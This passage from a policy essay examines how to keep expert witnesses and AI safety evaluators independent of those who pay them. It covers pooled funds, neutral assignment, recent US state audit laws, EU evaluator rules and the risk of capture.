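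With concurrent evidence, in which opposing experts testify together, each side still chooses and pays its own expert. The method may discourage exaggeration, because the person best able to spot a weak claim can challenge it immediately. If one expert found 4 cases of deception in 200 transcripts and the other found 30, for example, a judge could take them through the transcripts on which they differed and soon learn whether they disagreed about the facts or only about the meaning of "deception". The method suits Australia partly because judges there decide most civil cases without a jury. In an American jury trial, a judge who led the questioning might seem to favour one side, and jurors might side with the expert who debated better.

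**Blinded experts.** Robertson has proposed leaving the decision to seek an opinion with the lawyers but hiding their identity from the expert. A lawyer would pay an intermediary, which would pick a qualified expert and not reveal which side wanted the opinion. This should prevent the allegiance effect, but selection could return if the lawyer kept asking. Suppose that 5 of 20 qualified researchers think a chatbot's safeguards are inadequate. A plaintiff's lawyer who asks one of them at random has a 25 per cent chance of getting the opinion she wants. If she asks three, the chance that at least one will give it is:

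1 − (15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18) = 60 per cent

The jury would therefore need to know how many opinions she had bought. An AI expert might also guess who the client was from the question or the confidential documents that came with it.

### A pooled fund for AI testing

Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the company being tested from the choice of tester. Their proposal relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against stated criteria. It would work as follows:

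1. A law requires AI companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee rises with the amount and complexity of the work.
2. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs, and for which kinds of work.
3. A separately governed administrator collects the money. AI companies and IVOs have no part in running it, and a public body approves its budget and fees.
4. IVOs bid for each assessment by submitting a plan. The administrator, overseen by an allocation committee, compares prices only among bids that meet the requirements for expertise, staffing and security. The company can object to an IVO that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks the right qualifications, but can't choose one itself.
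5. The administrator pays as the IVO completes agreed stages of the work. An IVO earns no more for a favourable result, or for finding more faults.
6. Part of the money stays in a reserve for repeat tests and for investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto this work.

A separate authority would settle disputes about access. If an IVO still did not get the evidence it needed, it could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company could not pass by withholding records. The administrator would not see the findings, because Kalkar and colleagues fear the findings could affect how it treats the evaluator.

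The fund would remove much of the temptation to soften a report, because the developer could not punish a harsh one by hiring someone else. Evaluators would still want more assignments, but these would come from an administrator that gained nothing from a soft report and would consider independent reviews of their work.

Most of the precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite support compulsory fees better than they support neutral assignment. Compulsory fees fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets, but those companies still choose and pay their auditors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviewing their products since 1992, but the companies generally run or commission the clinical trials that it reviews. The Gujarat experiment is a closer match because it combined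 a central pool of money with random assignment, and it greatly reduced false reports.

The proposal differs from the Gujarat system in two important ways. First, the administrator would choose evaluators partly on merit. This makes sense where skills vary so much, but it gives the administrator more discretion than a lottery would. Second, the reserve would pay for a repeat test when there was a documented reason for one, whereas the engineers in Gujarat randomly chose which measurements to repeat. The oversight body would examine some randomly chosen assessments, but reviewing paperwork is less likely than repeating a measurement to reveal that the measurement was bad. It would be better to draw lots among the evaluators who meet the standard, and to spend some of the reserve on random repeat tests.

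A plan that Tech Policy Press published in July 2025 would create a similar fund without a law. Each leading AI company would contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the investment levels used in the plan. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate those who had worked with a single company for a set period.

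The sums seem realistic, given how much METR alone has raised. A voluntary fund could also start much sooner than one that needed a new law. But a company that disliked an assessor could refuse access or stop contributing, and the companies with the most to hide would have the least reason to join. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta cannot take back the initial $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board relies on Meta to add more.

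### What the new state laws require

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first state to make large AI developers hire an outside auditor, and the third, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on them. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to have an audit.

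| Law | Must a developer be assessed? | Who chooses and pays? | Main rules on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is large | The developer | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay can't depend on the result |
| California SB 813 | No | The law leaves the choice open, and the assessed company may pay market rates | An IVO must manage conflicts and be free of the company's control, and pay can't depend on the result |
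| California AB 1405 | No, but only registered auditors may do audits needed for compliance with state law from 2029 | The law leaves the choice open, and the audited company may pay a reasonable fee | Auditors can't have interests likely to impair their independence, or audit their own work |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the audit rule to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain computing threshold. The act doesn't define "financial interest". A large shareholding would surely count, but a court might have to decide whether the hope of being hired again also counts. The auditor must list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, so a reader might learn that one of them owned shares in the developer.

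The Illinois audit is also narrow. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, whose requirements include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks and following it. Because the developer writes the framework, it could set itself low standards and meet them, and an honest auditor could then report full compliance.

The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, without redactions, although the developer can forbid copying or require the auditor to read it on site. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, provided it explains the redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials also receive the redacted version, so they could face the same difficulty as the British committee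 that wants to read METR's full report on Anthropic.

California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The European Commission also requires evaluators to be free from the developer's financial influence. SB 813 separately asks IVOs to ensure that financial relationships don't affect their judgment, which is a weaker demand because an evaluator can say in good faith that its judgment is unaffected. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Their knowledge will be useful, but the engineers' employers will want criteria they can meet cheaply.

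SB 813 gives companies a reason to commission an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. An AI company could therefore defend itself with a report from an auditor it chose and paid. The plaintiff would be wise to treat that auditor like any expert hired by a party and ask to cross-examine her.

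AB 1405 restricts auditors' jobs at the companies they audit. It also requires auditors to keep their supporting records for ten years and tell the audited company about any important gaps in the evidence they saw, according to CalMatters. The state can investigate misconduct and remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants satisfy the law's independence rules by following their profession's standards, so the large accountancy firms will follow different independence rules from specialist testers.

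Connecticut is trying a pilot under a law that the governor signed on 2 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). The law allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five IVOs, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). A university policy institute will evaluate the results. The scheme is voluntary and uses safety standards that the state sets, according to Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs. Fathom is not neutral, since the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names it as the source of the Californian bill too. Kalkar and colleagues write that a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case.

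In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. A discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also rely on federally licensed IVOs and would protect them from lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct.

The enacted laws set standards for the auditor but do not have a neutral body assign one. Licensing can keep out incompetent or openly conflicted firms, but a developer could still shop among the licensed firms for the most lenient, as banks did with credit rating agencies. Illinois could close much of this gap with a modest amendment that let a state body assign the auditor from a list of qualified firms and bill the developer. Brundage and colleagues would keep a larger role for the market. They propose standard contract terms to stop companies from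 shopping for a favourable auditor, and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also say that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent study.

### Europe's panel and evaluators

The European Union comes closest to taking both powers away from AI companies, but only for some of its experts. The Commission chooses and pays the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The AI Act bars panel members from seeking or taking instructions from anyone, including the Commission. The panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert, without being asked, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert may lead the Commission to investigate.

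The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a particular model as part of an investigation. It published draft rules for these appointments in March 2026. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) considered them weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. Under the draft, the Commission would have to consider shared ownership, management, staff, resources and contracts over the previous 12 months. The draft did not require the experts to declare their interests, although members of the scientific panel must. The European Medicines Agency considers drug industry jobs held in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare interests from the past five years.

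Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He wanted the rules to cover research grants, free computing and unpaid advisory roles as well as contracts. These additions are sensible because many evaluators accept such support instead of fees. But his proposals dealt only with ties to companies that provide AI models, so an expert with a large grant from a campaigning organisation such as his own would not have had to declare it. A rule that covered funding from both kinds of organisation would be fairer and no harder to write.

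By contrast, developers appoint their own external evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that they can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the code generally agrees to have outsiders evaluate its riskiest models. The outsiders must have relevant expertise and secure ways of handling information, and must not depend on the developer or let it control their conclusions. The developer can go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early enough search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, found nobody qualified.

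That second exception is understandable while the field is so small, but a reluctant developer could exploit it by making the job unattractive. It could offer little time or insist on harsh confidentiality terms, then report that no suitable evaluator had come forward. The AI Office could prevent this by keeping a list of available evaluators and asking those who declined the job why.

### Too few qualified people

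A neutral body can assign experts only if enough qualified, independent ones are available. Suppose eight organisations can competently test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Two have recently sold services to the developer, another has a lead tester who used to work there, and two are busy, which leaves three. If the neutral body's conflict rules also excluded organisations whose funders had invested in a rival developer, there might be none left.

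The shortage of testers is real, but changing who assigns them would not increase the number needed, which depends on the amount of testing. If three organisations could do an assessment for a developer that chose them, the same three could do it for a fund. The shortage is a better argument against very strict conflict rules, which could be relaxed for a time. Kalkar and colleagues would let several organisations combine their skills, with one responsible for the result, and would spend part of the fund on training. Uuk would allow people to come straight from AI companies into evaluation work for the Commission until August 2028, when stricter limits on past ties would begin.

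Supporters of embedded assessment might add that neutral assignment, like rotation, would lose inside knowledge of a company's systems. Assignments lasting several years could give evaluators time to learn those systems. Evaluators would not have to worry about renewal if the company had no say in it, though a long assignment would do little about friendships with its staff.

Courts also have to find experts who can explain their work in public and withstand hostile questions. In 1999 the American Association for the Advancement of Science started a project to help judges find independent scientists. A similar service for AI could keep a list of researchers whose ties it has already checked, which might also persuade judges to consider appointing an expert earlier in a case.

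### A neutral body under pressure

The people who run a fund or licensing body can have interests too, as happened at the PCAOB, the main model for several of these proposals. The board inspects a sample of each large firm's audits and keeps the selection secret beforehand. Between 2015 and 2017 the accountancy firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of which of its audits the board would inspect. Some came from a former board employee KPMG had hired, and others from one still at the board who hoped KPMG would hire him. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff training exams.

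The PCAOB has also changed leaders after the presidency changed parties. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, removed its chairman in 2021, a few months after Joe Biden became president. Another chair resigned in 2025 at the request of the commission's new chairman, after Donald Trump returned to office. Congress went further with its own Office of Technology Assessment, closing it in 1995 when a new majority wanted to cut spending, even though equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats sat on the office's governing board.

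AI bodies are no safer from politics. The federal discussion draft would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, the main licensor of IVOs. The center was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Trump administration changed its name and mission. A government could license lenient evaluators to speed up AI development, or license only evaluators who share its fear of catastrophe. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body need not be part of government, partly to protect it from such political shifts. A private body might avoid political control, but it would probably recruit from the same small circle as the evaluators.

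Compulsory fees can also bring influence if the payers help decide how the money is used. The FDA negotiates with drug companies every five years over the fees and the deadlines for its reviews. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. If Carpenter and his colleagues were right, the deadlines put pressure on all the reviewers, so the companies did not need to influence any individual reviewer.

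A captured fund could do more damage than a captured evaluator. When developers choose their own testers, a lenient firm biases only its own reports, and another firm may contradict them. If a single fund administrator chose the testers and favoured leniency or alarm, nearly every official report could be biased in the same direction, and the agreement among reports would look like strong evidence.

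Supporters of neutral assignment can reasonably reply that an administrator might be captured, but a developer choosing its own assessor certainly has a stake in the result. A fund's designers can also limit the harm from capture with fixed terms, which make it harder to dismiss people for an unwelcome decision, and a public lottery among qualified evaluators, which leaves little for a politician or lobbyist to influence. The law should leave researchers free to test models outside the scheme, so that someone can contradict the official report.

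The Health Effects Institute, a research body that Kalkar and colleagues also mention as a model, is encouraging evidence that joint funding can work. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have shared its costs since 1980, and separate committees choose the projects and review the results. In the 1990s industry groups attacked two large studies that linked air pollution to early deaths. The institute arranged for independent researchers to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the findings, which supported stricter limits on pollution even though motor manufacturers had helped to pay for the work. However, the institute's two funders had opposing interests, and a fund financed only by AI companies would lack that balance.

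### An appointed expert whom nobody challenges

Defenders of party experts think that labeling an expert neutral can make mistakes harder to catch. In Cecil and Willging's study, judges reported that the outcome of a case almost always matched the court-appointed expert's advice. The experts may have been right, but a judge who appoints an expert because the subject is too difficult is poorly placed to notice the expert's mistakes, and jurors may assume that the court has vouched for the expert.

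Appointing one expert also hides disagreement. If the court picked one of the 20 researchers above at random, it would have a 75 per cent chance of hearing the majority view, that the safeguards are adequate, and a 25 per cent chance of hearing only the minority view, presented with the authority of a neutral expert. If it picked three at random, the chance that most of them held the majority view would be 86 per cent, and with five it would be 93 per cent. A panel costs more, and the majority of the field can still be wrong, but the court can see whether the panel's members disagree.

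Existing rules already give parties considerable room to challenge a neutral expert. Rule 706 lets both sides cross-examine the appointed expert and call their own, and it lets the judge withhold from the jury that the court appointed the expert. England is stricter about extra experts, but in *Daniels v Walker* (2000) the Court of Appeal said that a party with good reason to doubt a joint expert's report should be able to get another. These protections help a poor litigant less than a rich one, because she may not be able to afford someone to find faults in the neutral expert's work. She may still be better off than she would be facing the other side's expert with none of her own.

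Experts in English courts must also summarise the range of opinion on a disputed question and give reasons for their own view. This rule would be especially useful for court-appointed experts on AI. An expert who put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent would have to tell the court that respected colleagues put it far higher, and one who put it at 50 per cent would have to say that most put it lower.

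The risk is greater with reports to regulators, because nobody cross-examines the evaluators who write them. A pooled fund could use its reserve to pay a second evaluator to challenge the first one's report before officials rely on it. The second evaluator would need the same evidence and a fee that did not depend on finding a mistake. Officials could then hear the two evaluators together, as an Australian judge would, and ask each what result would have changed their mind.
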